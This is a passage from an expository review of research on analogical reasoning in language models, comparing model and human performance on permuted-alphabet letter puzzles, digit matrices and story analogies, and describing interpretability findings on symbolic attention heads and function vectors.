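|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people scored about the same in every alphabet, while all three models scored lower as the alphabet became less familiar, and lowest with symbols. The difference shrank on harder problems. People's accuracy also dropped sharply on problems that combined one generalization with a symbol alphabet, and on problems with three generalizations, both people and models did badly in every alphabet. So the finding that people can handle an unfamiliar alphabet and models can't comes mostly from the easy problems.

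The models generally passed the comprehension checks, in which Lewis and Mitchell gave them a new alphabet and asked for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 97 per cent of the time, even where letters had moved. GPT-3.5 was right only 75 per cent of the time when asked for the letter before a moved one, so it may have made some of its errors because it did not follow the new order.

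All these studies counted as correct only the answers that Webb and colleagues had judged the most abstract, so some answers marked wrong were defensible. For their first report on the work, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) checked a sample of wrong answers by hand. About 39 per cent of people's errors followed another rule that fitted the example, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and about 6 per cent of GPT-3's. The accuracy scores therefore slightly understate the gap between people and the models.

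### Moving the blank

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the Digit Matrices, the part of the original study whose results were hardest to explain by training-data contamination. In one version, the blank could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right. In another, symbols replaced the digits. They tested 301 people, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because GPT-3 was no longer available.

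| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original layout, where the blank was at the end, but fell far behind them once the blank moved. If the rows are 6 6 6, then 9 9 9, then 8, a blank and 8, most people would hardly notice that the gap is in the middle. GPT-4 could find the gap, since it gave the right position nine times out of nine on a simple grid. Performance may have dropped partly because a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, which is what language models are trained to do, but can't do the same for a blank in the middle.

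Replacing digits with symbols barely changed anyone's performance, which is evidence against the idea that the models depended on familiar digits. However, the symbol problems left out the rule in which digits rise or fall, because the symbols had no order. The models could match and combine symbols, but they failed with the symbol alphabets, where they had to use an order they had just read.

### Was it only counting?

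Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new alphabet introduced a hidden second task. They argued that a model must convert letters into their positions in the new order, which takes exact counting, and that language models count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They reused Hodel and West's alphabet with both spacings, and recruited 99 people for the narrow spacing and 97 others for the wide one.

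Without running code, GPT-4 answered 21.7 per cent of the problems correctly. When it could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's (P = 0.92). The code-running version got 22.5 per cent when Webb and colleagues told it not to use code, so the gain came from the code and not from some other difference between the two versions. Asking GPT-4 to reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but its accuracy remained well below people's.

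An earlier version of the reply by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) gives details that complicate the result. They tested GPT-4 with code on only 60 problems at each spacing, because they had to read its long answers by hand. A sample that small could miss a moderate difference between the model and people. GPT-4 got 70 of the 120 problems right, or about 58 per cent. It failed all 20 problems that asked it to fix a sequence, though 16 of those wrong answers followed another rule that fitted the example. It also failed nine of the ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence at the wide spacing. In those nine, it assumed a gap of one between letters instead of running code to measure the gap. In the tenth, it ran the code and got the answer right.

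Webb and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 might have seen Hodel and West's problems in training, since the problems had been online for some months before its training data ended. GPT-4 with code did almost as well on a second shuffled alphabet that they made. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training data predated the problems did about as badly as the newer one.

Lewis and Mitchell argue that solving these puzzles doesn't require working out that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first, only understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in the new order. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string puzzles to involve no arithmetic. On this view, a model that turns letters into numbers and subtracts has avoided the problem the puzzle was meant to pose. Webb and colleagues answer that people reason by analogy by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one,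 and that GPT-4 did this without being told to.

The two sides' measurements of GPT-4 are compatible because they test different skills. Lewis and Mitchell found that it could name the next letter in a new alphabet almost perfectly. Webb and colleagues found that, given two letters, it could say how far apart they were only 10.8 per cent of the time. The puzzle needs both skills. To solve "mqa becomes mqt", a solver has to see that t is one step on from a, which GPT-4 was bad at, and then look up the letter one step on from t, which it was good at.

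Seeing how two things are related was the first of Spearman's two steps, so if GPT-4 couldn't tell how a and t were related, it is odd to call that a separate skill that only supports analogy. In defence of Webb and colleagues, the relation is an arbitrary fact about positions in a list, and someone who lost their place in the list might still be able to reason by analogy. The reply covers only letter strings, so it doesn't explain why scores fell when the blank moved.

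### Children and a row of symbols

If models fail because an unfamiliar alphabet takes extra work, children should struggle with it too. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues tested this in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024; published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026). They compared 42 Dutch schoolchildren aged seven to nine and 62 adults with four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma-2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Everyone attempted five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet and in an ordered row of keyboard symbols, `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`. In the easiest symbol puzzle, `* @` becomes `* %`, so `~ $` becomes `~ {`.

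| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

The children's scores barely changed across the three alphabets, but every model did worse with Greek letters than with Latin ones, and worse again with symbols. Three of the four models beat the children in the Latin alphabet, and all four did worse than the children with symbols. The Greek results were closer than the paper's title might suggest, since Llama-3.1 beat the children and Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o came near them.

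To find out why, Stevenson and colleagues tested the models on parts of the task. All four could repeat a letter in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the alphabet's order. They had trouble with rules that involve the previous letter or the one two places ahead. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a 2026 paper, found a similar imbalance in two small open models even in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, they had largely mastered the "next letter" rule but not the "previous letter" rule. That difference is perhaps unsurprising, since language models are trained to predict what comes next.

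Claude 3.5's results don't fit the counting explanation well. When Stevenson and colleagues asked the model directly which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another, it did well in all three alphabets. Its analogy score still fell from 68 to 46 per cent. It seems to have had the necessary skill but either not used it or not combined it reliably with the rest of the problem.

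The models and people worked under different conditions, though. Stevenson and colleagues allowed the models only ten tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, too few to work anything out in writing. But they also gave the models a worked example that people didn't get, and chose the wording that suited the models best. People saw Greek letters, while the models saw the letters' names, such as "alpha" and "beta".

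### Five models in November 2026

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answered immediately, not from reasoning models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) show that the best newer models do better. They gave five models 1,200 permuted-alphabet problems from the 2025 reply by Webb and colleagues, 100 for each combination of six rules and two spacings.

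| Model | Maker | Adjacent letters | Letters two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | Moonshot AI | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 58.67% | 29.50% |

GPT-4 without code had solved about a fifth of such problems, whereas GPT-5.4 solved about 98 per cent. GPT-5.4's score depended partly on how much reasoning Long and colleagues allowed. At the lowest of three settings, it solved 89.33 per cent of problems with adjacent letters, ten points less than at the highest. GLM-5.3 took the longest, at about 64 seconds a problem against 11 for GPT-5.4, but had the lowest score.

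Several models again did worst at fixing a sequence. At the wider spacing, Kimi-K3 solved 48 per cent of those problems, GLM-5.3 7 per cent and Qwen3.8 3 per cent. Some of these failures may come more from reading the problem differently than from poor reasoning. In the order m, q, a, t, z, the change from mqzt to mqat could mean "repair the sequence" or "put an a in third place". Long and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly, so a model that consistently took the second reading would score close to zero.

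Long and colleagues also used a single alphabet, taken from Hodel and West, who put it online in 2023. Any of the tested models may therefore have trained on text that contains it. Contamination probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5.4's score, since the other models had the same chance to train on that text and did worse. Shuffling the letters again, as Webb and colleagues did for GPT-4, would be an easy way to check, but Long and colleagues leave that to future work.

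Long and colleagues also take their human figure, 51.5 per cent at the wider spacing, from a study by Webb and colleagues. The online volunteers in that study earned three dollars for a session of up to ten minutes and found the wider spacing clearly harder. Hodel and West's students, working for course credit, did about as well with it as with ordinary problems. Four of the five models beat 51.5 per cent, but they might not all beat a group of motivated students. Long and colleagues sensibly treat the figure as context and not as a matched comparison.

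### Missing analogy or missing skill?

People's steady scores in a new alphabet show that the new problems are no harder for people, but they are usually taken as evidence that the problems are no harder in general. A person can run a finger along the printed alphabet, while a model that must answer at once has to find the right position, work out the step between letters and apply it before it writes its first letter. Equal difficulty depends on the solver, so the second safeguard that Wu and colleagues asked for is much harder to meet than the comprehension check.

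Developmental psychologists have found that children may fail a test because they misunderstood the question or forgot part of it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It defines a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability under test, such as the reading required when an arithmetic test uses word problems. Using the Digit Matrices, the study compared two ways of scoring the same model: having it write the answer, and checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the other options. Models did better on the second measure, which shows that a model can assign the right answer the highest probability and still fail to write it. The gap was widest for smaller models and those with less training.

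This defence can excuse almost any failure, because someone can point to a side skill that the model may have lacked. It is only convincing if its proponents name the skill and measure it separately, as Webb and colleagues did. Their explanation holds up fairly well for GPT-4 on letter strings. It doesn't fit Claude 3.5, which could navigate the unfamiliar alphabet but still did worse at the analogies, and it doesn't address the moved blank.

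GPT-5.4's result suggests a broader version of the explanation, that earlier models may have lacked a reliable way to carry out several small steps in a row. Writing the steps down or running code provides one. If this explanation is right, the critics were correct that GPT-3 lacked the "very general capacity" that Webb and colleagues attributed to it, but any who took its failures to show a limit on all language models were wrong. Nobody has confirmed it, because Long and colleagues measured only answers and Stevenson and colleagues have not rerun their study on reasoning models.

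Success on a permuted alphabet rules out the explanation that a model has only memorised the order from a to z. It doesn't show that the model would notice an analogy nobody had pointed out, or handle one whose parts correspond less neatly. Outscoring people doesn't show this either. Hodel and West remark that adults would outscore children on these puzzles, yet nobody would conclude that children can't reason about new problems. All 1,200 problems in the 2026 test were of the simplest kind, with a target that differed from the source only in its letters. Lewis and Mitchell's harder items, on which people scored between 26 and 36 per cent, would be a more informative test of the newest models.

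Puzzles like Copycat's xyz, where the obvious rule breaks down, can also be posed in an unfamiliar alphabet. In the order m, q, a, t, z, if mqa becomes mqt, the target atz poses the same difficulty because z has no successor. The counterpart of the answer wyz is qtz. In a worked solution that Webb and colleagues published, GPT-4 added a line of code to handle running off the end of the alphabet, although the problem didn't need it. The code went back to the first letter, which would turn atz into atm.

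## Do models see the shared structure when two stories look different?

The source and target in a letter puzzle look alike and sit side by side, but in everyday life a helpful analogy may connect two situations that look nothing alike, and nobody points out the connection. Psychologists call an analogy near if both situations come from the same domain and far if they come from different ones. For example, the story of the hawk who gives away her feathers is a far analogy to the story of the country selling computers, but would be a near analogy to a story about an eagle who gives away hers. According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), people generally find near analogies easier, but far ones do more to encourage new solutions.

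Solving a problem by analogy takes both mapping and retrieval, which means finding a useful source in memory. Someone who is good at mapping may still never think of the right source. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that researchers often study retrieval by giving only some people a hint that earlier material might help with a problem.

### The tumour and the fortress

The best-known experiments of this kind, in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), used a problem from Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour, and surgery is impossible. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy only the tumour?

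One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants found it, both after prompting. People tend not to think of rays as divisible, and more participants found the solution when Duncker wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that only a large force would set off. The general needs his whole army, so he splits it into small groups that take different roads and arrive at the same time.

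The general corresponds to the doctor, the fortress to the tumour, the army to the rays and the small groups to the weak rays. The match isn't perfect, because the mines threaten the army itself, while strong rays threaten the tissue around the tumour. That difference disappears if the solver describes both obstacles more abstractly, as reasons why a single attack at full strength won't work.

In the first experiment, all ten students who read the story and heard that it could be a hint proposed the converging rays, and none of the ten who read no story did. Other students read versions in which the general found a road without mines or dug a tunnel. Of those who read about the tunnel, 80 per cent proposed operating to reach the tumour, although the problem rules out surgery. So an analogy can also lead people to a bad solution.

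Later experiments varied whether people got the hint:

| What people had read | Hint? | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| The fortress story, which they could reread | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory | No | 20% of 15 |
| The fortress story alone, from memory | No | 41% of 17 |

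The two groups that memorised three stories recalled the fortress story about equally well, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference between 92 and 20 per cent. Twelve of the 15 people without a hint said it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of the 15 had noticed the analogy and used it successfully.

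They also tried giving people the story after work on the problem had begun, as if it were useful information found by chance. This didn't help, since 35 per cent then found the solution without a hint. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made people significantly more likely to give the analogous solution.

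### GPT-3 and the tumour

Webb and colleagues, whose tests of GPT-3 began the dispute over letter strings, also gave the model the tumour problem. Given only the problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After reading the fortress story, it proposed the converging rays and, when asked, could identify the corresponding parts. When two unrelated stories were added, it suggested the injection again, but it returned to the converging rays when told to consider the earlier stories.

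This looks very much like the human pattern, but Webb and colleagues presented the test as preliminary and qualitative, and gave no solution rates. GPT-3 may also have seen the experiment in its training data. It could name the year and journal of Gick and Holyoak's paper, although Webb and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the analogy. It failed when given the problem alone, which suggests that it wasn't simply repeating a known answer. But web pages about the experiment describe the story and the solution together, so the story might have prompted a memorised answer. The best evidence against this is that GPT-3 also succeeded with less famous source stories.

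In another test, taken from research on children, the solver had to move gumballs into a bowl that was out of reach, using objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. The source analogy was a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles. GPT-3 identified the main correspondences between the story and the problem when asked, but mostly proposed elaborate contraptions that could not work. Webb and colleagues attributed this to its poor understanding of physical objects. Solving a problem by analogy therefore requires adapting the source's solution to the target as well as mapping the two correctly.

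### Choosing between two stories

Most of the evidence about models and far analogies comes from multiple-choice questions. Webb and colleagues used 18 sets of stories that Gentner and her colleagues published in 1993. The solver reads a source story and two targets and chooses the better analogy. Both targets contain much the same events as the source, but only one has the same causes.

In a story set from Lewis and Mitchell, the source is about a mule called Julius who sees some pears, thinks they are rotten and wants to get one to check, but they are too high and he is disappointed. In the correct target, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to see if she is right, but can't afford them. In the incorrect target, she wants the records, can't afford them and then tells herself they are probably boring. Her low opinion of the records is why she wants them in the correct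 target, but in the incorrect one she forms it only to console herself.

*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the far analogies, GPT-3 chose correctly 67 per cent of the time and 54 students did so 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4 got 75 per cent in the original study. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that GPT-4 had done much better when the correct story came first. They repeated the test with GPT-4 and about 240 people, and also rewrote the correct stories so that they no longer matched the source sentence by sentence.

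| | Correct story first | Correct story second | Both orders | Correct story reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 78% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% | 86% | 72% |

GPT-4 did better than people overall, but its accuracy depended on the order of the answers, which has nothing to do with the analogy. Rewording lowered GPT-4's score more than people's, but with only 18 stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether that difference was real.

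Inani and colleagues' result strengthens the suspicion that the wording reveals the correct answers. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a vector and chose whichever target was closer to the source. This simple measure of text similarity was right for 78 per cent of the sets. The two targets were usually almost equally close to the source, so the difference was small, but a model could use it too.

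Inani and colleagues also tested four newer models, asking each question 100 times, half with the answers in one order and half in the other. GPT-4o got 82 per cent and the larger version of Llama 3.1 got 85, about the same as the students. When the models first wrote themselves hints comparing the stories, those two scores rose to 89 and 92 per cent. But models and people mostly did poorly on different stories. GPT-4o-mini, the smallest GPT model, was the only one whose scores across the 18 sets correlated reliably with people's (0.53), and only without the hints. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models compared the stories the way people do.

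### When the wrong story looks more similar

A larger test varies surface resemblance and structure separately, as structure-mapping theory recommends. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *ARN*, built about 1,100 questions, each with a source story, an analogous story and a distractor. They counted two stories as analogous if both illustrated the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain". Either candidate could resemble the source on the surface or not:

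| | Same proverb | Different proverb |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters, actions or setting | Near analogy | Near distractor |
| Different characters, actions and setting | Far analogy | Far distractor |

The hardest questions offer a correct answer on a different topic from the source story (a far analogy) and a wrong answer on a similar topic (a near distractor). In one, the source story is about someone who struggles with too much work, keeps going and gets a raise. The wrong answer is also about trouble at work but ends in rejection. The correct answer is about a breakup and ends with a couple's second anniversary.

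Every model that Sourati and colleagues tested could recognise most near analogies. On far analogies, without solved examples, GPT-4 scored below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, probably because it tended to choose the story that looked more like the source. Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best model still scored only halfway between chance and the human score. A shared proverb is a looser criterion than a full mapping between parts, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. But people scored much higher than the models, which suggests that most of the answers are clear enough.

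Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to two small open models in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*. They also built YARN, a hybrid program in which a language model splits each story into events and describes them more abstractly, so that "Johnny had too many projects" becomes a workload and a struggle. People wrote such descriptions by hand for the older Structure-Mapping Engine. A second component then pairs the events one to one, much as that engine does, and chooses the story with the best overall match.

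| | Near analogies | Far analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning step by step | 79% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly | 76% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 41% |
| YARN with Qwen3-8B, no abstract descriptions | 67% | 24% |
| YARN with Qwen3-8B, best result on far analogies | 63% | 47% |

Reasoning step by step made Qwen much better at near analogies but worse at far ones, so it doesn't seem to have stopped surface details from misleading the model. Abstract descriptions nearly doubled YARN's score on far analogies. This supports Hofstadter's view that finding the right description is a large part of making an analogy, although YARN still did no better than chance.

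Another benchmark, StoryAnalogy, uses much shorter stories and multiple-choice questions with four options. ChatGPT's best score on these questions was 44.2 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for people, according to Donvito and Lieto's review. YARN scored up to 46 per cent.

These results may be a poor guide to the strongest reasoning models of late 2026. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are old, and the two models Khojasteh and colleagues used are small. Donvito and Lieto noted in 2026 that nobody had systematically tested systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. Newer models do much better on letter strings and may well do better on stories too.

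The most recent evidence is *ARCANA* (October 2026), a benchmark of far analogies inspired by the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test. People solved its tasks reliably, and models did worse. A method based on Copycat's idea of letting one concept slip into another improved the models' scores, but they still had difficulty. Models are therefore probably still weak at far analogies, although ARCANA doesn't test whether they can see past the details of a story.

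### Borrowing from a pickle

Far analogies can also help people come up with ideas. The inventor of Velcro, for example, got the idea from burrs stuck to his dog's fur. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, tested whether drawing on a randomly chosen source makes ideas more original. They asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for everyday products such as backpacks and sofas. Some had to transfer a property from an unrelated thing, such as a cactus or a symphony orchestra, while others started from something users needed.

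OpenAI's reasoning model o3 rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same short style to hide differences in how people and models write. About ten volunteers then rated each idea from 1 to 5. People's ideas averaged 2.57 for originality when they started from a need and 2.93 when they had a source. The models' ideas were rated more original than people's on average, but having a source did not make them more original. With a source, the highest-scoring models were o3, at 3.83, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 3.76.

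The effect depended on semantic distance, or how far apart the product and the source were in meaning. Liu and colleagues estimated this from the Wikipedia articles on each. More distant pairs led to more original ideas from both people and models. Almost any source helped people, but o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gain only in the more distant half of the pairs, where it was 0.12 of a point. For the most distant tenth, the gain was 0.24.

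The most original tenth of people's ideas with a source matched the models' on originality, but raters found them much less useful, by 0.81 of a point. One person's idea, a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

People tended to carry over how the source looked or felt, while the models more often carried over how it worked. Given a pickle and a car, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches. Liu alone scored this difference, for all 1,400 ideas that had a source, so the result rests on her judgement. Among people's ideas, those that carried over more of how the source worked were more useful but only slightly more original.

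This seems to contradict the story benchmarks, where surface resemblance misled models, but Liu and colleagues gave the models only one source and no similar-looking wrong answer. Models also know more than most volunteers about how things like pickling and cactus spines work. When told to answer like an artist attentive to appearance, the models proposed pickle-green cars too. When told to answer like a lazy person, they wrote less but still mostly transferred structure, which is some evidence that lack of effort alone doesn't explain people's results.

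### Noticing an analogy without a hint

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can map a source that the task supplies. Letter strings, story pairs and the product experiment all specify what to compare. Researchers have done the least testing of retrieval, which is finding a source in memory. The closest test is the tumour problem with unrelated stories added, but the fortress story was still in GPT-3's prompt. GPT-3 had to recognise that the story was relevant, but didn't have to find it in memory.

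Webb and colleagues argued that GPT-3 could not search its memory for past situations, because it had no lasting memory of particular episodes. Once the fortress story was no longer in its input, it went back to suggesting the injection. But a model has also learned an enormous number of possible sources in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that models gain little from a supplied source because they already reach distant ideas without one. If so, models may be better than people at retrieval, but their experiment recorded only the finished ideas, so it can't show where they came from.

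The hint method could test this, though not with the tumour problem, since its solution probably appears many times in current models' training data. Researchers would need a new problem whose solution has the same structure as something well known in another field. They could ask a model to solve it many times, both without a hint and with a hint to look for a parallel elsewhere. A much higher success rate with the hint would mean that the model could use the parallel but didn't find it unprompted. For people who had memorised three stories, the hint raised the success rate by 72 percentage points. There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for any current model.

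## What happens inside a model when it solves an analogy?

Two models can give the same correct answers even if one applies a general rule and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work on the test. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) produced such shortcuts on purpose by training small neural networks to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. In some training sets any token could play any role in a pattern, while in others each token always played the same role, so a network could do well by learning which token went with which role. Both kinds of network scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary test items. When Li and Webb swapped the roles, the networks that had learned fixed roles from a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed.

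Li and Webb could write that test because they knew what the shortcut was. Outsiders don't know which shortcuts are in a commercial model's training data, which is one reason the dispute over permuted alphabets has lasted. Long and colleagues still called the question open in late 2026. Some researchers have therefore begun to study how models compute their answers instead of the answers themselves.

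### Hidden states, attention heads, probing and patching

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 of them. Each layer adds to the hidden state, partly through attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

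Probing means training a small classifier on a model's hidden states, for example to tell whether a prompt contains pairs of opposites. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Patching means copying an internal state from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied state affects the answer. Researchers can also switch off attention heads to find out whether the model needs them.

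### From tokens to variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used these methods to look for a general procedure. Their co-author Taylor Webb had started the dispute over letter strings with his study of GPT-3. Their main task used patterns of random tokens, so that a model couldn't rely on associations between them. A prompt might contain "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe" and a gap. The answer is "ks", because the third token repeats the first, a rule called ABA. Under the other rule, ABB, the third token repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe". Llama 3.1 70B solved 95 per cent of these problems after two examples.

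Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the tokens within each example and label the last one by its role. The second "iac" gets the label A because it matches the first token, and "ptest" gets the same label.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the labels from the earlier examples to predict the next label, which is A.
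- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the token that has the label A in the unfinished example, which is "ks".

To show that a head carries a label and not just a token, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules. The partner of the prompt above contains "ilege iac iac" and "yi ptest ptest", then "ixe ks". It follows ABB, so its answer is also "ks", and each of its examples ends in the same token as before. Copying information about the tokens from this prompt into the first one should not change the answer. Copying the labels should make the model treat the first prompt as ABB and answer "ixe".

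They measured the effect with the scores (logits) that a model gives each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities:

effect = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") after patching − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") before patching

If "ks" led by three points before patching and by one point after, the effect is two. Patching moved the model towards "ixe" at the end of each example in the early layers and at the end of the whole prompt in the middle layers, the two places where labels should matter. For the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens. Patching in the later layers changed which token the model favoured.

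Switching off the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When Yang and colleagues switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result. They also trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the first two kinds of head, and it was more than 98 per cent accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens. The outputs kept some information about particular tokens, so the labels are not perfectly abstract.

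Yang and colleagues tested 13 models and found the same arrangement in the 9 newer ones, which came from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The other four, all versions of the older GPT-2, did badly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in letter-string problems that use the next or previous letter, and in word analogies with synonyms or opposites. In the word analogies, the models used somewhat different heads for different relations.

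Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, asked what the examples in a prompt contribute. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, got 17 per cent of ABA problems right after one example and 99 per cent after ten. Wessel copied the outputs of the three kinds of head from ten-example runs into one-example runs, which raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. With no examples at all, copying the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads raised it from 1 to 56 per cent. The same two-token prompt produced the ABA or the ABB answer, depending on which kind of run the copied outputs came from. Wessel concludes that the model already contains the circuit and that examples strengthen the signal passing through it.

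This is good evidence that models don't solve these problems by retrieving similar text. But the answer is always one of two tokens already in the prompt, and the model only has to detect which tokens are the same. Using the story of the general and the fortress as an analogy requires much more than matching tokens.

### Does a model have a vector for "opposite"?

Symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that other researchers had already found by a different method. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and added up the outputs of a small number of important heads. The sum is a list of numbers, called a function vector, that makes a model perform the task without examples. Adding the vector for opposites while a model processes the prompt "fast:" can make it produce "slow". In Llama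 3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a head's importance for function vectors and its importance for symbolic induction.

In Gemma 2-2B, Wessel used a function vector to raise accuracy on ABA problems given without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. With the nine retrieval heads switched off, the vector raised accuracy to only 13 per cent. The vector supplies the rule, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn that rule into an answer.

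*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that a function vector depends on the question format as well as the relation. The researchers studied seven relations, including opposites and causes, in versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They presented each relation as word pairs in English, as word pairs with answers in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were almost unrelated when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple choice.

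Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in any format. They called the sum of those outputs a concept vector. To compare the two kinds of vector, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added a vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points.

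| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Word pairs with French answers | Start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors carried over the language or layout of the questions they came from. The concept vectors were more consistent, but they usually had weaker effects. The two kinds also came from mostly different heads: among the top 20 heads of each kind, no model had more than four in common. So these models represent relations abstractly, but less abstract representations affect their answers more.

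These results limit what we can conclude from the three-stage account. If symbolic induction heads produce function vectors, the rule in those vectors may be independent of a prompt's tokens but still depend on its layout. Yang and colleagues varied the tokens much more than the layout, so they would not have detected such a dependence.

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next" in two sizes of Llama 3.1 and found no stable ones. The models' representations depended on familiar lists, such as the alphabet and the days of the week, or on whether the items were words or letters. This fits the finding by Stevenson's other team that models did worse than children with an ordered row of symbols. A model may have learned what comes next in each well-known list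 without learning "next" as a relation that applies to any list.

### Finding a relation and carrying it over

People find it hard to work out the relation in an analogy, but fairly easy to apply it once they have it. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) report that models often struggle with both steps. They tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on items such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to ...", where the answer is George Orwell.

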